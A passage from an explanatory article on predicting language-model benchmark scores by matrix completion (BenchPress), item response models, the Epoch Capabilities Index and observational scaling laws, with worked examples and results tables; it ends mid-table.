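Two other results suggest that the general factor reflects more than size. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task's scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explained less than half of the variation in the dominant factor.

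Kearns then compared how well three methods predict scores on a new task. He treated each of the 19 tasks as the target in turn and estimated capabilities from the other 18. Each method learned from the lowest 80% of the target's scores and predicted the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% of scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Method based on PCA | 1.47 |
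| Size alone | 3.56 |

The errors are on a transformed scale, not in score points. The structured model beat PCA on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 64% of the time. One task, Temporal sequences, accounts for about 70% of the gap. Both methods did much better than predicting from size alone, which is further evidence that scores on other tasks carry information that size does not.

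The structured model is also hard to apply to leading models because it needs their parameter counts. Published counts were available for only 25 of the 84 models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data.

Even if Kearns were right about size, the correlations could still be used to predict missing scores as long as they hold, whatever causes them. The cause matters when a new model might break the pattern, and Epoch AI's article describes two possible causes. In what Burnham calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each.

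Existing benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. In that world, a developer could neglect or deliberately suppress one ability without lowering the scores used to estimate that ability.

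## Filling in missing scores by matrix completion

BenchPress uses the two-factor pattern to estimate every empty cell in its matrix. Its technique comes from recommender systems, which predict how a viewer would rate an unseen film from the ratings viewers have already given. BenchPress treats models as the viewers and benchmarks as the films.

### How BenchPress calculates a score

The calculation has four steps. First, BenchPress converts percentage scores to logits. A score of exactly 0 or 100 would have an infinite logit, so the program moves such scores slightly inward. It does not convert scores on the few benchmarks that use other units, such as chess-style ratings.

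Second, it standardises each column by subtracting the column's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. A standardised score of 1.0 is one standard deviation above the average of the models tested on that benchmark. This puts percentages and ratings on the same scale.

Third, BenchPress fits this formula to the known scores:

prediction = global level + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

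The global level is the average of all the standardised scores. The model offset is the model's average minus that level, and the benchmark offset is the benchmark's average minus that level. The last two terms are the rank-2 correction, which uses two factor values for each model, u₁ and u₂, and two loadings for each benchmark, v₁ and v₂. A model that is relatively strong at programming might get a positive correction on a programming benchmark and a negative one on a mathematics benchmark.

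Standardising sets every column's average to zero, so the global level and the benchmark offsets are zero, and the formula reduces to the model's average plus the correction. BenchPress so describes each model with three numbers, its average and two factor values, which is one more than the name "rank 2" suggests.

To find the factor values and loadings, BenchPress minimises

Σ(x − prediction)² + λ(Σu² + Σv²)

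where x is a known standardised score. The first sum covers only the cells with known scores. The second part is a penalty on large factor values and loadings, and λ, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos set to 0.1, controls its strength. The penalty matters because there is little data for so many unknowns. Three numbers for each of the 84 models and four for each of the 133 benchmarks (an average, a standard deviation and two loadings) make 784 numbers, and only 2,604 scores are available to set them.

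The formula multiplies unknown factor values by unknown loadings, so BenchPress can't solve for both at once. It uses alternating least squares, which starts with random numbers and solves for one set at a time. The method holds the loadings fixed and finds the best factor values for each model by ordinary regression, then holds the factor values fixed and finds the best loadings for each benchmark. It repeats these two steps until the numbers settle. Because the result can depend on the starting numbers, BenchPress averages the completed tables from ten random starts.

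Fourth, it reverses the first two steps to turn each prediction back into an ordinary score.

### One cell by hand

Suppose a model's standardised scores are 1.0 on a programming test and 0.2 on a mathematics test. Its average is 0.6, so it is 0.4 above its own average in programming and 0.4 below it in mathematics. To keep the arithmetic short, assume a single factor on which the two tests have loadings of 0.5 and −0.5. The best factor value for the model is then

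(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.1) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67

The 0.1 in the denominator is the penalty. Without it, the factor value would be 0.8.

The missing score is on a third test with a loading of 0.6. The correction is 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.4, and adding it to the model's offset of 0.6 gives a standardised prediction of 1.0. If the third test has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.0 in logits, the predicted logit is 0.4 + 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.4. As a percentage, that is 100 / (1 + e^−1.4), or about 80%. The test's average alone would have given 60%, and adding only the model's offset would have given 73%.

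With just one known score, the correction is always zero, because a single score equals its own average. BenchPress then places the model equally far from the average on every other benchmark. The penalty does not apply to the model's offset, so one lucky result raises all of the model's estimated scores.

### Accuracy on hidden scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose this method after comparing 84 combinations of seven transforms and 12 prediction methods. For each combination, they ran a held-out test on half of each model's known scores, repeating it with different random choices to get about 20,000 predictions. They selected settings such as the strength of the penalty on separate scores, so the test scores played no part in that choice. These are some of the results on the logit scale:

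| Method | Hidden scores predicted | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| BenchPress (offsets and rank-2 correction) | 100% | 4.63 |
| Regression on similar benchmarks | 79% | 4.69 |
| Regression on similar models | 72% | 4.69 |
| Soft-Impute at rank 2 | 100% | 5.10 |
| Probabilistic matrix factorisation | 100% | 8.16 |
| Benchmark average | 100% | 10.04 |

BenchPress's error is less than half that of guessing each benchmark's average. The regressions fit straight lines that predict one benchmark's scores from another's, or one model's scores from another's, and combine the best few predictions. They do about as well as BenchPress but leave a cell blank when they have too little data, for example when no similar benchmark has at least five models in common with the target. The blank cells are probably harder than average to predict, so the table probably overstates the regressions' accuracy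 relative to BenchPress's.

Soft-Impute fills in the missing scores with guesses, finds the closest rank-2 table, replaces the guesses with that table's values, and repeats. Its error is only about half a point higher than BenchPress's, which suggests that much of the accuracy comes from the pattern in the scores rather than from a particular algorithm. The choice of scale has a similar effect. On the scores set aside for choosing settings, the BenchPress method had an error of 5.20 points with logits and 5.95 with raw scores.

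BenchPress also worked on other data. Its error was 4.43 points on the August 2026 version of the matrix, 2.87 on HELM and 2.89 on Every Eval Ever. The smaller errors on the last two do not necessarily mean that it worked better there. Guessing each benchmark's median gives an error of 4.12 points on HELM, only 1.25 more than BenchPress, and 7.00 on Every Eval Ever, 4.11 more.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report median errors because a few large errors would dominate an average. Anyone relying on a single estimate therefore also needs an error range.

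For some purposes, the order of the models matters more than their exact scores. The researchers compared pairs of models on the same benchmark, with at least one score hidden. The estimates put 83.8% of pairs in the right order, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. They were less reliable for identifying the best models. In rankings that mixed real and estimated scores, the predicted top tenth typically contained 72.4% of the models that belonged there.

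### Language models as score predictors

A language model can also predict a missing score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the target model's known scores and those of the five most similar models that had scores on the target benchmark. Its median error was 3.50 points when the prompt included the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 when labels such as "Benchmark A" replaced them. BenchPress, which never uses names, had an error of 4.63 on the same scores.

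The names may help because GPT-5.5 has learned something useful, such as which models are good at programming, or because it has memorized the published scores. This experiment can't separate the two explanations, because every hidden score was already public. Memorization wouldn't help with an evaluation that nobody has run, so 3.50 is probably too optimistic for that case. On the other hand, the prompt asked for a quick estimate and told GPT-5.5 not to show any calculations, so 4.70 may understate what a language model could do with the numbers alone.

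Comparing a model's errors on scores published before and after its training data ends is one way to check whether it is relying on memory. Park and colleagues did this when they studied predictions made from written descriptions that contained no names and no table of scores. GPT-5's average error was 14.7 points on papers from 2023 and 2024 and 14.6 on papers from 2025, which came out after its training data ended. Memory therefore seems to have helped little once the names were removed.

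GPT-5's predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the true scores from 2025. On a subset of predictions in which it expressed high confidence, its average error fell to 9.9 points, still about twice BenchPress's median error. The two errors are not directly comparable, because an average differs from a median and the tasks were different. Most of the other language models did only slightly better than guessing the overall average.

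### Predicting newly released models

Hiding scores at random makes prediction easier than it would be for a new release, because the model being predicted still has many known scores and the table may include its successors. To imitate a new release, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models released between January and November 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 known scores. They predicted each model's other scores using only the 23 to 59 models released before it and one, five or ten of its own scores, chosen at random.

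The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The 9.20-point error is close to that of guessing benchmark averages in the earlier comparison. BenchPress cannot determine from one score whether the model is strong in general or only on that test.

Part of the improvement from five revealed scores to ten arises because the researchers counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 known scores, so revealing ten makes ten of its 21 errors zero, and the median is the smallest of the 11 real errors. The 0.5 points reported for this model is therefore the error of BenchPress's most accurate prediction and understates its typical error.

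Grouping the 27 models by how many known scores they have shows the effect. Each figure below is the median of the models' errors.

| Known scores | Models | One revealed | Five revealed | Ten revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–29 | 10 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 30–39 | 7 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 40 or more | 10 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

With one score revealed, the three groups have similar errors. With ten revealed, the models with the fewest known scores appear by far the easiest to predict, because the automatic zeros make up the largest share of their errors. The bottom row is the best guide to the real trend, though its figures are still somewhat too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the most known scores (79), had errors of 9.1, 7.0 and 5.7 points. Revealing a handful of scores helps a great deal, but the error on unseen benchmarks is unlikely to be as low as 2.57 points.

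The test differs from a real release in other ways. It left out any hidden score for which BenchPress could make no prediction, so it provides little evidence about entirely new benchmarks. It revealed scores at random, whereas developers choose which results to announce. The cutoff was based on the models' release dates, so some of the older models' scores may come from tests run later.

### What makes a score hard to predict

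Errors vary widely between models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured each error as a percentage of the true score, so missing a score of 50 by 5 points is an error of 10%. In the May 2026 matrix, the typical error for the hardest model to predict was about 40 times that for the easiest. The median model had an error of 7.6%, and 74 of the 84 models were below 15%, while the other ten had much larger errors.

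To find out why, the researchers tested 16 possible explanations. For features they could not change, such as a model's size, they checked whether the error rose or fell with the feature. For the rest, they removed some of the evidence and checked whether the predictions got worse. They accepted the eight explanations whose effect was clear both in points and as a percentage.

Three of the eight concern the benchmark. A missing score is harder to predict when few models have taken the benchmark, when no other benchmark closely tracks it, and when its scores are widely spread. A separate experiment roughly indicates the size of the first effect. On 23 benchmarks with plenty of data, the median error fell from 5.8 points when BenchPress was given five models' scores to 4.7 when it had 20.

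The other five factors concern the model. Predictions are worse for models that have few known scores, have no close match among the other models, score low overall, or do not reason step by step before answering. They are also worse when the other models in the table are older. The researchers predicted scores for the newest third of their models from three known scores each, using either the oldest third or the middle third as evidence, and the oldest third gave worse predictions. Predictions for new releases will therefore become less accurate if nobody updates the table.

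Removing every other benchmark in the same category as the one being predicted, such as all the other mathematics tests, unexpectedly made no clear difference to the predictions. BenchPress relies on correlations between scores, and scores on different subjects are often correlated, so a shared subject is a poor guide to whether one test can substitute for another.

Removing models from the same developer had no clear effect either, but the evidence for this is weaker because the result for percentage error had a 1.1% probability of arising by chance, just above the researchers' strict 1% threshold. Model size also showed no clear effect among the minority of models with published sizes.

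### Other ways to complete the table

BenchPress gives a single number for each cell. *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilistic matrix factorisation to predict scores for models that take both images and text. This method also multiplies factor values by loadings, but it generates many sets of both that are plausible given the known scores. The estimate is the average of the resulting predictions, and their spread indicates its uncertainty. A tester can then run the evaluations with the most uncertain predictions first.

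Factorisation alone works poorly when a new model has only one or two known scores. *STAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes up for the missing scores with documents about each model and benchmark. It removes any benchmark results from the documents and converts the text into numbers that help to set the factor values and loadings. GPT-5.1 then compares the estimate with the scores of related and similar models, and proposes an adjustment and a confidence between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the adjustment by the confidence and adds the result to the estimate.

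In one example, the factorisation predicted that the model InternVL3-78B would score 95.65 on an image-understanding test. GPT-5.1 found that similar models had scored between 86.8 and 88.2. The final estimate of 88.65 was within 0.15 points of the true score.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on a table of 285 models and 28 benchmarks. They kept the scores of 194 models released before January 2025 and hid 95% of the scores of 91 newer models, leaving each newer model with an average of 1.4 known scores.

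| Method | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Language model with descriptions only | 16.55 |
| Average of the model's and the benchmark's averages | 9.74 |
| Probabilistic matrix factorisation | 8.18 |
| Factorisation with written information | 6.47 |
| Full system | 5.69 |

The written information reduced the error by 1.71 points, and GPT-5.1's adjustments reduced it by another 0.78. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, before any of the newer models came out, so it could not have memorised their scores. The GPT-5.5 experiment lacked this safeguard. The improvement from GPT-5.1's adjustments suggests that a language model's background knowledge can improve an estimate even when the model hasn't memorised the answer. But on its own, GPT-5.1 did worse than simple averages.

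A third approach replaces the hand-designed formula with a neural network. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) introduces MatrixFormer, a network trained on more than a million artificial tables with gaps. The network learned to recognise many kinds of pattern and can fill in a new table in one pass, without further training.

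Saha and colleagues tried MatrixFormer on four tables of benchmark scores, including an early BenchPress matrix with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. They removed about a tenth of the models at a time, then revealed whatever scores those models had on up to 15 selected benchmarks. They compared MatrixFormer with kernel ridge regression, which predicts a score from the correlations between benchmarks.

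With 15 benchmarks selected on the BenchPress data, MatrixFormer's error was 0.91 standard deviations and kernel ridge's was 1.18. Kernel ridge did about as well as guessing each benchmark's average, so it was a weak baseline there. On a complete table of results for 5,452 models in the 57 subjects of MMLU, kernel ridge did slightly better than MatrixFormer, with an error of 0.27 against 0.29. MatrixFormer's advantage seems to be greatest when many scores are missing. These errors are in standard deviations and give extra weight to large misses, so they can't be compared with BenchPress's 4.63 points. The study did not include BenchPress's own method.

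Completing a table is hardest when a whole kind of benchmark has no scores. Wang and colleagues hid every result in mathematics, then did the same for reading text in images and for Chinese-language tests. To measure the error, they averaged the mean absolute error with a second measure that gives large misses more weight. Across the three subjects, the error averaged 44.0 points for plain factorisation, 42.6 for factorisation with written information, and 16.6 for the full system. GPT-5.1 could still compare the hidden tests' descriptions with those of familiar tests. An error of 16.6 points is still too large to separate most competing models. Wang and colleagues also warn against using predicted scores in place of thorough safety evaluations.

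## Estimating scores with item response models

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, uses answers to individual questions, whereas matrix completion uses only the overall benchmark score. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, so students who sat different exams can be scored on one scale. Researchers have mostly used it to shorten tests for language models, but it can also predict a model's score on a test it has never taken.

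### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the probability is 0.5. The units are arbitrary, so analysts often set the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

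The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which is how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

If a model's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty, its chance of success is 0.73 at a discrimination of 1 and 0.88 at a discrimination of 2.

Both formulas give a hopeless test-taker almost no chance, which is wrong for multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The three-parameter model therefore adds a guessing rate, c:

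P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

| Ability minus difficulty | a = 1, no guessing | a = 2, no guessing | a = 1, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

These models are closely related to factor analysis. In the two-parameter formula, the logit of P is a(θ − b), which is linear in θ. Ability (θ) is therefore a single factor, and a question's discrimination (a) is its loading on that factor.

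### From a few answers to a full score

Analysts start with a table of many models' right and wrong answers to every question, and find the question difficulties and discriminations that fit it best. A new model then needs to answer only some of the questions.

Suppose a new model answers three questions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a discrimination of 1. It gets the first two right and the third wrong. For any ability, the formula gives the probability of each answer, and multiplying the three gives the probability of this result. That probability is 0.27 at an ability of 0, 0.33 at 0.8 and 0.23 at 2. The best estimate of the model's ability is 0.8, where the probability is highest.

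If the model had got all three right, the product would keep rising with ability, and the estimate would be infinite. Analysts avoid this by also accounting for how common each ability is. If abilities follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for three right answers is 0.93. The estimate for the original two right answers out of three falls from 0.8 to 0.3, because three answers are weak evidence that a model is above average.

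In adaptive testing, a computer chooses the question with the most Fisher information at the current ability estimate. In the two-parameter model, this information is a²P(1 − P). For our model, with an estimated ability of 0.3, a question with a difficulty of 0.3 and a discrimination of 1 provides 0.25. A harder question, with a difficulty of 1.3 and a discrimination of 2, provides 0.42, so the computer asks that one, even though the model will probably get it wrong. If its difficulty were 3.3, the same question would provide only 0.01, because the model would almost certainly get it wrong.

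The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With 25 questions, raising the information of each from 0.25 to 1 reduces the standard error from 0.4 to 0.2.

To predict the full score, analysts count the correct answers they have and add the predicted probabilities for the remaining questions. If a model has been given 10 questions from a 100-question test and got 7 right, and the formula gives an average probability of 0.6 on the other 90, the predicted total is 7 + 54 = 61 correct answers, or 61%. The raw result of 70% was too high because the ten questions were easier than the rest. This correction works only if the questions that older models found hard are also hard for the new one. A model that misses easy questions and solves hard ones breaks that assumption, and analysts can treat this unusual pattern as a sign that the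 prediction may be unreliable.

Two projects from 2024 established this approach for language models. In tinyBenchmarks, Maia Polo and colleagues used item response models to estimate scores on large benchmarks, such as the 14,000-question MMLU, from about 100 selected questions. In metabench, Kipnis and colleagues reduced six popular benchmarks to less than 3% of their combined questions.

### A simpler method, and its failure on stronger models

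Careful selection of questions may matter less than these projects assumed. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of predicting a full score from at most 50 questions, including the two estimators from tinyBenchmarks. They used 19 benchmarks, each with complete answers from at least 84 models. They fitted each method on some of the models and used it to predict the full scores of the rest.

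The crudest method estimates a model's score by averaging its results on randomly chosen questions. If the true score is 70%, the average over 50 questions has a standard error of about 6.5 points, and halving that error would take four times as many questions.

When the researchers divided the models into sources and targets at random, every other method beat this plain average on more than half of the benchmarks. One of the best and simplest methods picks questions at random, then uses regression on the source models to learn how answers to them relate to the full score. It reduced the average error by 37% compared with the plain average and beat most of the methods that select questions carefully. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning how the answers relate to the full score.

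The researchers then tested extrapolation, which means prediction for models that are stronger than, or different in kind from, those used for fitting. They used the weaker models as sources and the strongest as targets, and most methods now did no better than the plain average. On ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, regression more than halved the error when the source models covered the full range of scores. When all the source models scored below 80%, regression still helped for similar targets, but its predictions became much worse for models above that range.

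Item response models cannot reliably estimate the difficulty of a question that every source model fails. The wrong answers show that the question is hard but give little idea of how hard, so the estimate depends largely on the analyst's starting assumptions. Such questions are often the ones that separate the newest models.

Augmented inverse propensity weighting was the only method that reliably beat the plain average in both settings. It predicts the answer to every question, measures the average error of those predictions on the questions the target did answer, and corrects the total by that amount. If the older models' results predict the target's poorly, the correction removes the resulting bias. But the method's advantage also shrank as the targets became stronger, and Zhang and colleagues describe the gains as generally modest. Across all the models, accuracy depended on how closely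 a target's answers resembled those of the sources.

This correction uses the new model's own answers to the shortened test, so it cannot be applied to an estimate for a test that nobody has run.

### Short forms of safety benchmarks

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks. Here, θ is how safely a model tends to respond, and a difficult prompt is one that draws unsafe responses even from fairly safe models.

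| Benchmark | Content | Models | Prompts or questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Adversarial prompts in 314 risk categories | 82 | 5,694 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Hostile dialogues written by people | 77 | 1,000 |
| HarmBench | Direct requests for harmful help | 77 | 400 |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions in seven safety categories | 29 | 11,435 |
| SimpleSafety | Quick screening in five areas of harm | 77 | 100 |
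| WMDP (Bio) | Biology knowledge linked to weapons | 29 | 1,273 |

The last benchmark differs from the others because it measures knowledge. A correct answer counts as unsafe, so a model that knows less biology appears safer.

The researchers held out ten models at a time, fitted the formula to the others, and checked whether a few prompts could rank the ten in the same order as the full benchmark. They repeated this with 70 to 100 random splits. Adaptive testing could achieve a rank correlation above 0.90 with at least 80% fewer prompts on every benchmark where any shortened version reached that level. On AIR-Bench 2024, it used up to 99.9% fewer prompts, which leaves fewer than ten per model. Fixed lists, which are easier to use because every model gets the same prompts, reduced the number by between 80% and 99.8%.

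These savings apply to ranking models, and a rank correlation of 0.90 does not guarantee an accurate score for any one of them. Safety decisions usually depend on how often a model responds unsafely rather than on whether it is safer than its rivals. Using fewer than ten prompts can also leave more than 300 of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories untested. Relying on so few prompts assumes that a model is about as safe in the untested categories as in the tested ones, but its safety on one kind of harm may not predict its safety on another.

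The fixed lists can also miss failures because the researchers discarded prompts with a variance of 0.01 or less across models. With this many models, even one unsafe response would push the variance above that limit, so the rule removes only prompts to which every model responded alike. Those prompts can't help rank the existing models, but a new model could be the first to fail one.

Item response models do help when scores bunch near the top. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated safety (θ) ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. On 1,000 prompts, a score of 95.7% corresponds to 43 unsafe responses and a score of 99.9% to one. Spagliardi and colleagues found that such a gap can amount to nearly five units of θ.

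### New questions and mismatched answers

All of these methods need older models' answers to the same questions. Two papers from 2026 relax that requirement in different ways.

Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, predicted answers to questions that no model had seen. Their method converts each question's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a small neural network turns this into a few traits. The logit of a correct answer is then

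α + u₁q₁ + u₂q₂ + …

where α is the model's baseline, the q values are the question's traits, and the u values are how well the model copes with each trait. The sum of products has the same form as BenchPress's rank-2 correction, but here the text of a question determines its traits, so the question needs no past answers.

The researchers tested this on 11 groups of questions, such as mathematics and factual knowledge. They measured how often the method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It did well on new questions from the group it had learned from. On a different group, it could still often rank the models on a given question, but its score for ranking questions for a given model was much closer to 0.5. Even these results are flattering because the paper reports the 90th percentile, which means nine tenths of the questions or models had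 results no better than the figure shown. Shang and colleagues say that the method should supplement direct testing, not replace it.

Models have often answered different questions, a separate problem that Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) addressed in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*. In the Every Eval Ever data they used, 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common.

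The PKPS method compares the text of models' responses. It converts every question and response into an embedding, then measures how similar two models' responses are, giving more weight to responses to similar questions. It uses these similarities to place every model on a map with a few dimensions, where models that respond alike are close together. Finally, it uses regression to relate the known scores on a benchmark to the models' positions on the map. The method can therefore estimate a model's score on a benchmark that model was never run on, using its responses to other benchmarks.

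The table gives the average absolute error in points. The rows labelled "none" are for benchmarks where the method had no answers from the model being predicted.

| Method | Questions answered per benchmark | Every Eval Ever | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the model's own answers | 8 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| Item response model | 8 | 13.9 | 34.3 |
| PKPS | 1 | 7.0 | 13.7 |
| PKPS | 8 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
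| Low-rank matrix completion | None | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| PKPS | None | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| PKPS combined with matrix completion | None | 6.9 | 10.0 |

Helm and colleagues say that PKPS can match a simple average with up to eight times fewer questions, and that the combined method reduces the error of matrix completion by up to 28%. Both figures fit the results on Every Eval Ever. On HELM, the combined method reduced the error by only about 5%, and PKPS with eight questions did worse than the simple average. Response text therefore adds much more information on Every Eval Ever than on HELM.

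The item response model did badly on both, and on HELM its error was almost the same with eight questions as with one. A likely reason is that it can't estimate a question's difficulty unless many models have answered that question, and the scattered data had too few answers per question.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scale of general capability behind Burnham's analysis of Claude models, combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula, as given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

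expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which plays the part of discrimination. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

One number per model and two per benchmark are enough to fill every cell of a score matrix. BenchPress's table has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, so this would take 350 numbers, less than half of the 784 that BenchPress estimates. Benchmarks that share no models can still be on the same scale if other benchmarks link them. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

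Claude Fable 5.2 has an ECI of 174, a record when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported it in *The Epoch Brief*. Its expected score on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08, follows in three steps:

1. Subtract the difficulty from the capability: 174 − 145.4 = 28.6.
2. Multiply by the slope: 0.08 × 28.6 = 2.29.
3. Apply the formula: 1 / (1 + e^−2.29) = 0.91.

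The prediction is 91%, and it uses no WeirdML result for this model beyond any that helped to set its ECI. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has the same difficulty but a steeper slope, so its expected scores change faster:

| Capability (ECI) | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

A steep slope makes a prediction sensitive to small errors in the capability estimate. If a model's true ECI is 147 rather than 150, its expected score falls from 72% to 58% on ARC-AGI, but only from 59% to 53% on WeirdML. When a model's capability is far above a benchmark's difficulty, the same error hardly changes the prediction, because the curve is almost flat there.

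In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes. The earlier version, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* still uses for one step, finds the single set of values that minimizes the squared errors plus a small penalty on extreme values. It measures uncertainty by repeating the fit on random resamples of each model's results. The new version is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope at once. A model's ECI is the average of its plausible capability values, and the published 90% interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) say that the new version justifies its uncertainty estimates better and allows direct comparison of models. Readers can now compare two models by counting how often one has the higher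 capability across the plausible sets of values.

The Bayesian version also estimates how widely real scores scatter around the curve on each benchmark. It assumes the scatter is greatest at an expected score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points around an expected 50%, the formula gives about 6 points around an expected 91%.

Epoch AI's new version uses a probability distribution that cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so it changes such scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. This could happen because, under the formula, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI taken alone implies a capability of about 178, while 99% implies about 167. Other benchmarks limit the effect in the full calculation, and Epoch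 AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. The earlier method was less sensitive to this choice because it summed squared errors in percentage points, and a difference of 0.9 points adds almost nothing to that sum.

Both versions keep the index's main simplification, which is to describe a model's capabilities with a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, acknowledges that one number cannot cleanly capture them and uses it mainly for simplicity. Two models with the same ECI get the same prediction on every benchmark, even if one specialises in programming and the other in mathematics. BenchPress uses a second factor to separate such models.

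Epoch AI partly makes up for this with separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. These use the same benchmark difficulties and slopes as the general index but estimate a model's capability only from its scores in that subject. Suppose a model has a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.21, its predicted score is 50% using the general ECI and 74% using the mathematics ECI.

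The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so selecting from its existing scores was not enough to build an index for cybersecurity. Epoch AI added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and fitted a joint model to produce a separate Cyber ECI.

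## Predicting stronger models with observational scaling laws

Developers and safety testers often want to estimate how a model stronger than any tested so far will perform. One way is to use a scaling law, a formula for how performance rises with the computing power ("compute") used in training. Finding one usually means training the same kind of model at several sizes, which few researchers can afford. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed a cheaper method that uses models other people have already trained and tested.

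### From benchmark scores to a curve

Models from different developers are hard to fit on one curve because developers get different results from the same amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues assume that developers differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into a few basic capabilities, and that those capabilities determine the score on a harder task in the same way for every model.

The method has three steps. First, PCA reduces a model's scores on standard benchmarks to three capability measures, S₁, S₂ and S₃, each a weighted sum of the scores.

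Second, each measure rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, C, within a model family. A family is a set of models that a developer trains in the same way at different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For each measure,

S = θ log C + ν

where θ and ν differ between families. A tenfold increase in compute always adds the same amount to S, and the amount is larger for families with a larger θ.

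Third, a logistic curve, the same S-shape that item response theory uses, turns the three measures into a score Y on the harder task:

logit(Y) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The β values and α are the same for every model family but differ between tasks, so researchers need existing scores from some models on that task to fit them. An optional extra term lets the curve start above zero for tasks where guessing gets some answers right.

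A prediction for a new model needs only the first and third steps. The method therefore works for models such as GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. The second step gives the result a convenient unit. Within one family, combining the two formulas gives

logit(Y) = w log C + b

so researchers can express any model's capability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

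### A worked prediction

Unscrambling words is one of the harder tasks. Ruan and colleagues published the fitted formula for this task as a set of weights on eight benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 1. Suppose a new model has the scores below.

| Benchmark | Score | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 0.67 | 3.02 | 2.02 |
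| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.87 | 5.73 | 4.99 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.84 | 2.44 | 2.05 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.45 | −1.06 | −0.48 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.50 | 1.21 | 0.61 |
| XWinograd (pronouns in several languages) | 0.82 | 2.48 | 2.03 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

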